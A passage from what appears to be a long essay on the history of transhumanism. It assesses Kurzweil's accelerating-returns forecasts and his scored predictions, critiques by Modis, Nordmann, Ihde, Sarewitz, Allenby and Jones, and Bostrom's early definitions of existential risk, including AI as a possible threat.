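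In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil tried to connect the law more directly to how people live, with a chapter arguing that life is getting exponentially better. He pointed to rising literacy, the spread of electricity and sanitation, and the decline of extreme poverty. These gains are real and very large, and they are the right kind of evidence for an optimist to use. But the share of people who can read cannot exceed 100%, so literacy must follow an S-curve, and governments taught most of their citizens to read long before the microchip. The evidence that life has improved is much stronger than the evidence that the improvement follows from Kurzweil's law.

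### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers is a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that come increasingly close together. He took one of his main data sets from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of his most persistent critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accused him of neglecting to define terms precisely, check data carefully and estimate uncertainty.

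Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is frank about the faults of his own data. He had collected 302 milestones from lists by various scientists and grouped them into 28 clusters. One list had no dates, so he supplied them. Another was his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all the milestones were about equally important. On that assumption, change accelerates whenever milestones get closer together, so the graph shows acceleration only if the lists' compilers chose events of equal importance.

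There is good reason to doubt that milestones have become more frequent, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis concedes that this alone could explain the whole pattern. Somebody had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. If every generation adds recent developments like this and forgets the ones its ancestors would have listed, milestones will always seem to crowd towards the present.

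Modis also fitted two curves to the data. On the exponential curve, further milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would be coming every six days, and infinite change would follow within a year. On the S-curve, the next milestones were due in about 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later counted none of the milestones due by 2018 on the exponential curve. He thought that the one due around 2033 on the S-curve could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones are only weak evidence against this exponential curve, because an admirer of Kurzweil could count the smartphone or deep learning as milestones, and Modis has no rule for excluding them.

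Modis also objects more generally that nothing natural grows exponentially for ever. He prefers the logistic curve, an S-curve on which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains before the ceiling. Its early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. The two differ by about 1% when the logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling, and by 15% when it is at 13%. A forecaster may therefore mistake the beginning of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis applies the same argument to the envelope of successive S-curves, which he argues eventually forms a larger S-curve and also levels off.

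This is a sound reason to doubt that any exponential will last, but it doesn't show when one will end, and Modis was a poor judge of that. In 2005, he argued that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but by the early 2020s more than 90% of Americans were online. In 2012, he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before it levelled off. Intel's Poulson processor, which he cited as a sign of the slowdown, had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about thirty times as many. His finding that an S-curve fits American economic output better than an exponential is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an exponential is practically the same as an S-curve with a very distant ceiling, so the S-curve can always fit at least as well.

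Modis adds that societies restrain runaway trends without anybody planning it. He notes that car accidents killed about 24 in every 100,000 Americans each year from the 1920s to about 1980, despite huge changes in cars, roads and laws. He concludes that society tolerates a certain level of deaths and that campaigners such as Ralph Nader act as its "unwitting agents". But the rate later fell by about half, while Americans roughly doubled the distance they drove. Modis attributes the fall to air travel, which is hard to believe given that people were driving more. Safer cars and stricter drunk-driving laws are more likely causes, and people had to argue for both. Modis's account is therefore deterministic, like Kurzweil's, because it has society following a curve whatever its members decide.

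### What cost data can establish

Computing is only one case, and Kurzweil chose it because its record is so striking. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws of progress using data they collected on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and electronics. For various dates in the past, they used each law to forecast later costs from only the data available by then, and measured the errors. The six included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

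Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The result helps Kurzweil, because it shows that costs follow regular trends in many industries besides his own. Nagy and colleagues also found that production tended to grow exponentially, which explains why the two laws did almost equally well. If each doubling of production cuts the cost of a solar panel by 20%, and production doubles every three years, then cost falls by 20% every three years, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. This weakens the assumption of inevitability, because a government that wants cheap panels can simply wait for them if Moore's law is right, but under Wright's law they become cheap only if somebody buys the expensive ones, and progress slows when people stop buying.

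Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, asked how far ahead such forecasts are useful. They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk with a drift, which means that it falls at some average rate but receives an unpredictable shock every year, and that the shocks accumulate. They tested this on 53 technologies, having set aside those that showed no clear improvement. In the simplest form of their model, the variance of the forecast error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows in proportion to

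τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks. The other arises because the forecaster has only estimated the average rate, and a small mistake in a rate compounds.

With 20 years of data, the expression is about 6 for a forecast five years ahead and about 146 for one 45 years ahead, as from 2000 to 2045. The typical error is the square root of the expression, so it is nearly five times as large for the longer forecast. If a five-year forecast is usually wrong by a factor of 1.5, a 45-year forecast is usually wrong by a factor of about 7. This is not too damaging for Kurzweil, because if performance doubles every year, a factor of 7 is a delay of less than three years. He argued similarly in 2001 that even a large mistake about the brain's computing power would shift his dates by relatively few years.

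Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost about $1,600 in 2022, or a little under $1,000 in 2000 dollars, manages about 83 trillion ordinary calculations per second, or some 660 trillion very imprecise ones. Kurzweil's figure is about 240 times the first number and 30 times the second. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every year, closing that gap would take five to eight years, and real doublings have taken longer. But he was right about the general direction, and few people in 2001 expected anything like that card.

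Even an accurate forecast of a technology's cost is a poor guide to its social effects. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, by a factor of roughly 190,000. American life expectancy was about 77 years in both years. Covid-19 and drug overdoses held down the later figure, and cheap sequencing has helped many people with cancer and rare diseases. But how long people live also depends on what they eat, which drugs they take and whether they can see a doctor, and cheaper sequencing changes none of these. Researchers could use the cost curve to work out which studies they could afford, but not to predict how much healthier the country would be.

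### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, many of them about everyday life. He scored the 2009 list himself. Of the 147 predictions he counted, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and so claimed a success rate of 86%. Admirers still repeat the figure, and *Futurist predictions* gives the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as an example.

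Stuart Armstrong, who also examined Kurzweil's predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them, giving each volunteer the statements in a different random order. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that the volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group rated them more harshly. Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

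| | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | about 12% | 46% |
| 2009, separate group | 30% | about 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The gap between 86% and 42% comes partly from different readings of the predictions' wording. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted music players clipped to a sleeve and jackets with pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he included the printer on the desk and expected chips with several processors to bring the total to a dozen. Readers who took the predictions in their ordinary sense scored them lower. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they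 are almost impossible to refute.

The score also depends on how the text is divided into claims. Suppose a forecaster writes two paragraphs of four claims each, and the last three claims in each paragraph depend on the first. One paragraph comes true and the other fails. A scorer who counts each success separately but treats the failed paragraph as one mistake gets four out of five, or 80%, while a scorer who counts every claim gets 50%. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil might have used the more flattering method. Easy claims can also raise a score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true.

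Kurzweil gave his predictions by decade, and his best defence of the late ones is a comparison with his critics. He argues that they expected the inventions centuries later or never, so a delay of a few years leaves him closer to the truth than they were. For example, he predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one for 2012. The defence is fair if the question is whether something is possible, but three years matter a great deal to a ninety-year-old waiting for a treatment for ageing. In 2002 he accepted a stricter test, a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to convince judges in conversation that it is human.

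Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. But nobody knows the chance rate, because nobody asked a comparison group to make predictions in 1999. Kurzweil's accuracy fell sharply between the ten-year and the twenty-year list, as expected if errors accumulate with time. Some of the worst failures for 2019 were predictions about virtual reality, such as phone calls with life-like three-dimensional images and convincing artificial touch. One commenter noticed that Kurzweil did better on software, and that speech recognition and machine translation had arrived at about the time he expected, though few people in 1999 could have predicted this from the methods then in use.

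### Experts who expected too little

Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress in AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was again substantially underestimating progress.

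One surprising result that was given an 8.6% chance proves little, since about one in twelve such results should happen. An underestimate that recurs across several tests is stronger evidence that cautious experts can err in a consistent direction, and it weakens the case for rejecting Kurzweil's forecasts merely because they sound extravagant. But the institute's benchmarks measure what an AI system can do in a test, while Kurzweil's failures for 2019 were largely about products he expected people to use every day. Experts can therefore underestimate test scores in the same year that Kurzweil overestimates how much the same technology changes daily life.

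## Early critiques from philosophy and the social study of technology, 2002–2016

In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited a report for the US National Science Foundation, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to merge and greatly extend what human bodies and minds can do. Ideas that extropians had discussed on a mailing list were now being considered in government research policy, and philosophers and scholars of technology began to criticise them. While Modis had questioned whether technology was improving as fast as Kurzweil claimed, these critics asked how much anyone could conclude about society even if it was.

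### From "if" to "then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann had coordinated a European report on the same technologies, and he came to think that much of the ethical debate about them was a mistake. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes a kind of argument that starts from a technology that may never exist and ends with a demand on people alive today. His clearest example concerns ageing:

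1. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder.
2. Research may one day make it possible to stop ageing.
3. So anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the first step, which is about a world that has the treatment. The conclusion is about our world, so it also needs the premise that the research is likely to succeed in time to save somebody, which only biologists could supply. Nordmann quotes Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for a cure for ageing, as seeing no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing, but he names nobody who made the full accusation.

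He finds the same slide in extrapolations. Participants in a workshop on brain–computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. They suggested that at a similar rate of progress patients might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. The date is hard to explain. Speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or about 7,200 bits at eight bits a letter. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would have reached 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about 22 letters. If it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, they would have matched speech by 2013.

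In 2023 two Californian teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The implants detect attempts to move the lips and tongue, so they don't contradict Nordmann's argument that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts. But anyone who concluded from his article that fast communication by implant was too remote to discuss would have been wrong.

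Nordmann also accuses enhancement's defenders of shifting the burden of proof. People who warn about global warming first have to show that it is real, whereas Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord asked opponents of cognitive enhancement to show that they were not merely biased towards the status quo. Under their test, someone who thinks that both raising and lowering human intelligence would be bad has to explain why the present level is best. Nordmann objects that nobody should have to justify ignoring a technology that may never arrive. His complaint is fair for people who ignore enhancement, but the test applies to people who say that enhancement would be bad, and they have already agreed to consider what would happen if it arrived.

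Nordmann is less persuasive about AI. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that a picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as treating an uncertain event as though it were as likely as not. But Bostrom claimed only that the chance was too large to ignore, and the AI systems that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 suggest that he was right about that.

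Nordmann's practical worry is that ethicists have limited time. While they debated mind-reading machines, surgeons were already implanting electrodes deep in patients' brains to relieve tremors and depression, and could change a patient's mood by flipping a switch. Schick's *Lessons for the Future* (2014) later found that few of the technologies in the enhancement debate had developed far enough to raise the questions ethicists were discussing. In *Against nanoethics*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the British physicist Richard Jones argued that early ethical debate also makes an untested future seem credible and even inevitable, so people stop asking whether they could steer the technology elsewhere.

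The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was a red herring. She thought ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, which would sometimes be a remote possibility of very great harm. For example, a committee might have a year to spend on one of two problems. Work on brain electrodes would certainly prevent 10 serious injuries. Work on a technology with a 1% chance of arriving would prevent 5,000 if it arrived, or 50 on average, so Roache would choose that technology. If the chance were 0.1%, the average would fall to 5 and she would choose the electrodes.

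The answer therefore depends on a probability, which often comes from people who want the technology to arrive. Roache's principle is right about how to use a reliable probability, but Nordmann warns about where unreliable ones come from. Waiting for better information isn't always safe. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while it is new, when people don't yet know what it will do, but hard to change once they know, because too many people depend on it by then.

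Later writers also defended speculation. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation brings out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that demanding practical impact from all bioethics could wrongly restrict the field. Nordmann could agree with much of this. He thinks imaginary enhancements are a good way to ask what we want to be, and objects only when somebody presents them as foresight.

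### Ihde on trade-offs

Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, thought that transhumanists picture future devices as all gain and no loss. In Metanexus' *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?*, he followed the format of Francis Bacon's 1620 warning to scientists about four "idols", or habits of mind that lead people into error. Ihde's four, which IEET reprints, are Paradise, Intelligent Design, the Cyborg and Prediction. He uses Paradise for the fantasy behind much talk of technology, and Intelligent Design for an overestimate of our ability to design things.

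He argues that every technology people have used gives them something and takes something else away. A telescope enlarges the moon but hides the rest of the sky. If transhumanists describe future technologies only by what they add, they are describing something unlike any technology we know. Artificial hips, for example, have spared millions of people pain, but around four in ten wear out or fail within 25 years. Someone who got a new hip at 60 and lived to 160 might need several more operations, each riskier than the last if the rest of the body had aged.

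Ihde's article appeared in an issue of *Global Spiral*, the Metanexus Institute's magazine, that was critical of transhumanism. According to IEET's *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009), ten transhumanists answered in a second issue. In *H+: True Transhumanism* (2009), Max More called Ihde's idols mostly "straw positions". Another contributor, the philosopher Russell Blackford, argued in *H+: Trite Truths About Technology* that the critics' reminders were true but trite, and that it would be condescending to assume most transhumanists had never thought of them.

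More's reply works against the idol of Paradise. The first of his 1998 principles is "Perpetual Progress", and someone who expects improvement to continue for ever doesn't expect a perfect final state. The reply is weaker against the idol of Prediction, because in the same text he forecasts that change will vastly expand people's opportunities. Knowing that technologies have drawbacks also doesn't mean that he accounted for them in that forecast.

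Still, Ihde's argument doesn't refute the optimists, who can accept that every technology has drawbacks as long as the gains are larger. They can point to vaccines and anaesthetics, where the gains were enormous. Smallpox vaccination left most people with a sore arm and a scar, but hardly anyone would prefer smallpox. To make a stronger case, a critic needs a way to predict which technologies will do more good than harm.

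### Three rules for technological fixes

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed such a test in *Nature* in 2008. They wanted to explain why research had done so much more to prevent disease than to teach children to read. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives their three rules:

1. The technology must largely contain the cause and effect that link the problem to its solution.
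2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three. The effect comes mostly from the vaccine itself, so a nurse needs little skill to give it, and it protects children even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. Anyone can see whether fewer children fall ill. Researchers have been improving the same basic technique for more than two centuries.

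Reading lessons are different because their results depend so much on the teacher, the child, the school and the home. A method that works in one classroom may fail in the next, and Sarewitz and Nelson say that no method has achieved lasting dominance. When knowledge isn't built into a device, people have to apply it through training, incentives and organisations. Progress is then much harder but still possible, as the spread of literacy through public schooling shows.

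The rules are useful for thinking about enhancement because they apply to a technology together with a goal. If the goal of a hypothetical memory pill is to help someone remember a list of words, success depends mostly on the pill, and a simple test can show whether it worked. The pill may even have a technical core, since doctors already prescribe drugs that slightly ease memory loss in dementia. If the goal is better marks at school, teaching and motivation matter too. If the goal is a wiser society, the pill contributes very little, and people disagree about what would count as success.

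In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz let experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule and then combine the scores. They require that a higher score on any rule never lowers the result, that the rules count equally, and that a zero on any rule makes the result zero. Multiplying the scores satisfies these conditions. The scores below are invented for illustration.

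| Technology and goal | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vaccine, to prevent a disease | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Memory pill, to recall a list of words | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Memory pill, to raise school marks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Memory pill, to make society wiser | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The pill is the same in the last three rows, but its score falls about 70-fold as the goal becomes more ambitious. An optimist who moves from the first of these goals to the last without new evidence is making a much weaker claim than it seems.

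Almudi and colleagues also show that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a scientific theory to guide him or a standard core to improve, so a funding agency using these rules would probably have rejected him.

Sarewitz and Nelson's main application of their rules has not done well so far. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that they recommended research on removing carbon dioxide from the air in preference to low-carbon energy. Over the next decade or so, the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90%. According to the International Energy Agency, air-capture plants were removing only about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2022, when the world emitted about 37 billion tonnes from energy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because governments spent far more on solar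 power than on air capture. But it suggests that the rules can fail to account for how subsidies and growing sales make a technology cheaper.

### An aeroplane at three levels

Sarewitz and Braden Allenby, an engineer at the same university, developed the contrast between a device and its setting in *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011). According to ASU News' *Book explores human-technology co-evolution*, the book grew partly out of an academic project on transhumanism that the Metanexus Institute supported. Allenby and Sarewitz distinguish three levels at which one can describe a technology, using air travel as an example.

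At Level I, an aeroplane is a machine that carries people quickly and very reliably from one place to another, and passengers can easily tell whether it has worked.

At Level II, the aeroplane is part of a system of airports, airlines, security checks and schedules. According to an essay on a Colby College website, problems in this system, such as overbooking or bad weather elsewhere, can strand passengers whose own aircraft is working. Even when nothing goes wrong, the system limits the benefit of a better aircraft. If a flight takes one hour, and getting to and from the airports and waiting in them takes another three and a half, doubling the aircraft's speed would cut the journey time by only 11%.

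At Level III, air travel changes society and the natural world, which change air travel in turn. In a review of the book in *Humanity+*, Lake writes, for example, that flying helped to create mass consumer capitalism and consumer credit. It also changed terrorism and added to global warming. Allenby and Sarewitz think that nobody can predict such effects, because the people and institutions involved keep adapting to one another. They admit that the boundaries between levels are vague. Lake puts the spread of diseases such as SARS by air travel at Level II, while the Colby essay puts the spread of disease at Level III.

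They argue that transhumanists infer that society will improve from the fact that a device will do its job, although success at Level I is no guide to outcomes at Level III. They conclude that this inference is a category mistake, like expecting peace between nations because aircraft can safely carry diplomats. For example, they reject the idea that parents could end racial discrimination by choosing their children's genes. They argue that even if the technique worked perfectly, it would leave the causes of discrimination in place and have other effects that nobody could foresee. They find the same mistake outside transhumanism. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011) mentions their view that the American government confused military power at Level I with national security at Level III when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

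A review of *The Techno-Human Condition* in *The Humanist* replied to the first premise. The reviewer argued that transhumanists already discuss unforeseen consequences, but that their enthusiasm distracts outsiders from this more careful work. The early record partly supports this. Bostrom made his hopes depend on global security and wide access, which are matters for Levels II and III. The book's criticism applies better to More's forecast, because he didn't explain how institutions would turn faster science into better lives. Lake liked the book but thought it was also unfair to opponents of enhancement, since many of them urge caution without rejecting every technological change to human nature.

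The argument continued in *Slate* in 2011, where Allenby debated Kyle Munkittrick of the IEET and Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement. Reason's *Debating Extreme Human Enhancement Over at Slate Magazine* quotes Munkittrick's opening claim that people want to exceed their biological limits. If he is right, enhancements will at least give many people something they value. In Slate's *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* (2011), Allenby accepted that the simplest test is to offer people an enhancement and see what they do. But he added that what one person wants depends on what others have. If a quarter of the population enhance themselves, he can still compete, but if three-quarters do, he becomes "the new subnormal". High sales would then prove little, as with the height treatment that Ann and Ben both bought.

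Allenby applied his second premise to both sides. He doubted that Gottlieb Daimler, looking at his new engine in 1885, worried about climate change or the politics of Middle Eastern oil. He therefore thought it was a mistake to base present policy on any imagined future, good or bad. His example was a campaign to ban nanotechnology. The campaigners feared a hypothetical disaster at a time when virtually all electronics already had parts small enough to count as nanotechnology.

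This goes too far, because some large effects are partly predictable. In 1896, eleven years after Daimler's engine, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. He didn't foresee how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he thought the warming would take many centuries and make Sweden's climate more pleasant. He understood the mechanism but misjudged the social change, roughly as Allenby's distinction would lead one to expect. Knowing the mechanism was still valuable, and a government that ignored all hypothetical dangers would have ignored the danger of warming.

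Allenby himself also predicts, as Vinge did, that competition will make powerful technologies hard to stop. His examples include Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops and Japan's restrictions on guns, which ended badly when American warships arrived in 1853. Both examples are less clear than he suggests. European farmers still grow very few genetically modified crops, and Japan limited guns for about two centuries before another country took advantage of this. If outcomes at Level III are as unpredictable as he says, he can't be confident that restraint will fail.

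### Many technologies at different speeds

Allenby wrote of accelerating change "across the entire technological frontier". Richard Jones, who had praised Nordmann on his blog, rejected that picture in a short book, *Against Transhumanism* (2016). He argued that there are many technologies, which improve at different speeds for different reasons, and no single thing called technology that speeds up or slows down. Transhumanists' hopes depend on several technologies at once, including medicine and materials, so rapid progress in computing doesn't show that the rest will arrive on time.

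Airliners, for example, still cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, although the computers in their cockpits are vastly better. Medicine is a starker example because drug research became less productive as computers improved. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, which gives optimists some encouragement, but it had lasted about six decades, too long to count as a brief delay.

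Even if people could measure progress in every field, they would still have to choose how to average it, and several valid methods give very different results. Take three technologies over twenty years. The first doubles its performance every two years and ends up 1,024 times better, the second improves by 5% a year and ends up 2.7 times better, and the third doesn't improve at all. The ordinary average gives a 343-fold improvement. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root, gives a 14-fold improvement. A product that uses all three and can only be as good as its worst component hasn't improved.

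Kurzweil's answer, that other fields are becoming information technologies, fits badly with the history of drug discovery, at least up to 2010. Vinge's argument is harder to answer, because he expected machines that are better than people at research, and research is an input to every technology. Such machines could speed up many fields together, though probably not at the same rate, since building things and testing drugs on patients would hold some of them back.

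Jones thought physical details mattered as much as speed. He argued that nobody now alive would have their mind copied into a computer, because brains lack the neat division between hardware and software that engineers build into computers, and how brains work depends on individual molecules. This objection is independent of the one about different speeds, since the necessary scanners may improve much more slowly than the computers even if he is wrong about brains.

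### Which assumptions survive

The critics attack different parts of the optimists' forecast, and some of them share assumptions with the people they criticise.

| Critic | Assumptions weakened | Assumptions accepted or left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nordmann | Inevitability, steady progress | Shared benefits |
| Ihde | Steady progress from better devices to better lives | Inevitability, shared benefits |
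| Sarewitz and Nelson | Separate effects, for problems such as reading | Separate effects, for problems such as infectious disease |
| Allenby and Sarewitz | Separate effects | Inevitability, at least in Allenby's case |
| Jones | Inevitability, steady progress across all fields | Steady progress in some fields |

The assumption of separate effects, that a technology's effects don't depend on the institutions around it, is the weakest of the assumptions as a general rule. But vaccination shows that some devices keep most of their value in very different institutions, so an optimist can still make the assumption for a particular device after checking how much of its benefit depends on them. Even a vaccine's benefit depends on people accepting it. The United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, more than in any year since the early 1990s, because too many parents had declined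 a vaccine that was as effective as ever.

The claim that progress is steady holds up for single technologies with a long record, such as those whose costs Farmer and Lafond studied, but Jones gives good reason not to extend it to technology as a whole. Whether technological change is inevitable is less settled. Nordmann and Jones show that a forecast can make a technology look inevitable when it isn't, but neither shows that a country could easily refuse a technology that its rivals wanted.

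None of these five critiques directly tests whether the benefits of technology are shared. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, came closest by asking whether new technologies introduced into an unequal society tend to benefit the rich and powerful most. They found striking examples of this in military and medical research, then looked for kinds of research that reduce inequality. Smallpox vaccination is one of the best candidates, since the poor had suffered most from the disease. But the vaccine had existed for more than 160 years before the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967, and the last natural outbreak ended only after another ten years of searching villages for cases and vaccinating the people around them.

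## How transhumanists came to frame AI as an existential risk, 2002–2019

Allenby thought it a mistake to base policy on any imagined future, but Bostrom thought some were so bad that somebody had to study them in advance. He spoke about them in 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he then invited comments on a longer version, which he hoped would give a better view of the threats. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, partly to continue this work, according to Bloom, Pace and colleagues in *Existential risk*.

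Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the fear of human extinction by machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. They also describe how scientists warned in 1955 that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. But they date the study of existential risk as a single field to the early 2000s, and find that its first wave rested on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

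Transhumanists expected technology to give people control over matter, ageing and intelligence, and anything powerful enough to do that could also kill everyone. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer from the extropians' mailing list, helped to found the organisation that became MIRI because he wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years, he still believed such an AI would be extremely powerful, but had concluded that it would probably destroy humanity unless its designers first learned how to give it the right goals.

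### What counts as an existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) makes two small changes to this definition. First, the extinction has to be premature, so it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity achieved most of what it could and then died out as the universe ran down. Second, the potential has to be for *desirable* development, so nobody can identify every existential risk without deciding what kind of future is good.

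The later paper sorts existential risks by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable world government blocks new technology |
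| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity but irreversibly wastes most of its potential | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Hostile aliens conquer it |

In 2002, before AI became the main worry, Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among possible causes of sudden extinction, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. His example was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but called this a subjective opinion.

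Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if ten billion people lived in peace and good health for a million years under a government that forbade new inventions. He compares that outcome with what a technologically mature civilisation could achieve. It could settle other planets and get far more out of each unit of energy and matter, and so support astronomical numbers of very long and fulfilling lives. He adds that permanently ruling out any deep change to human biology might also be a catastrophe, since he defines "humanity" as intelligent life from Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*.

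The transhumanist ideal is therefore part of the definition. Kass, who feared mastery over human nature, might welcome a future in which nobody ever achieves it, and Bostrom would put that future in the same category as extinction. He accepts that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition, and that moral theories disagree about how bad one would be. In 2002, though, he argued from this classification that we should not blame technology for existential risks, because without it we would have no chance of avoiding them. That is true only because he counts a world without advanced technology as a disaster. Someone who wants only for people to survive and live decently could reasonably blame technology for most of the danger.

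### The value of a very long future

The size of the possible future also led Bostrom, an enthusiast for technology, to advocate caution. He supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. If people settle space or live as software, the figures become much larger. He concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls maxipok.

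By this reckoning, delay does almost no harm. A century is one ten-millionth of a billion years, so waiting a century for a technology would be worthwhile if the wait raised humanity's chance of survival by more than about one part in ten million. In this context, Bostrom describes even a delay of several million years as brief.

People alive now would not survive a century's delay, as Bostrom had noticed in 2002. He wrote that if what we want is for as many of us as possible to live to see a posthuman world, then even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk. He left the question open, but it divides transhumanists, because those who want to escape ageing have a reason to hurry that those who count all future people equally do not.

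The large numbers are also less useful in practice than they seem, because nobody can tell whether a particular law or research grant lowers the risk by one part in 100 million or raises it by the same amount. If it raises the risk, the expected loss is as large as the expected gain would have been. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp later objected to how far this moral outlook had shaped the whole field.

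### Fuller's complaint

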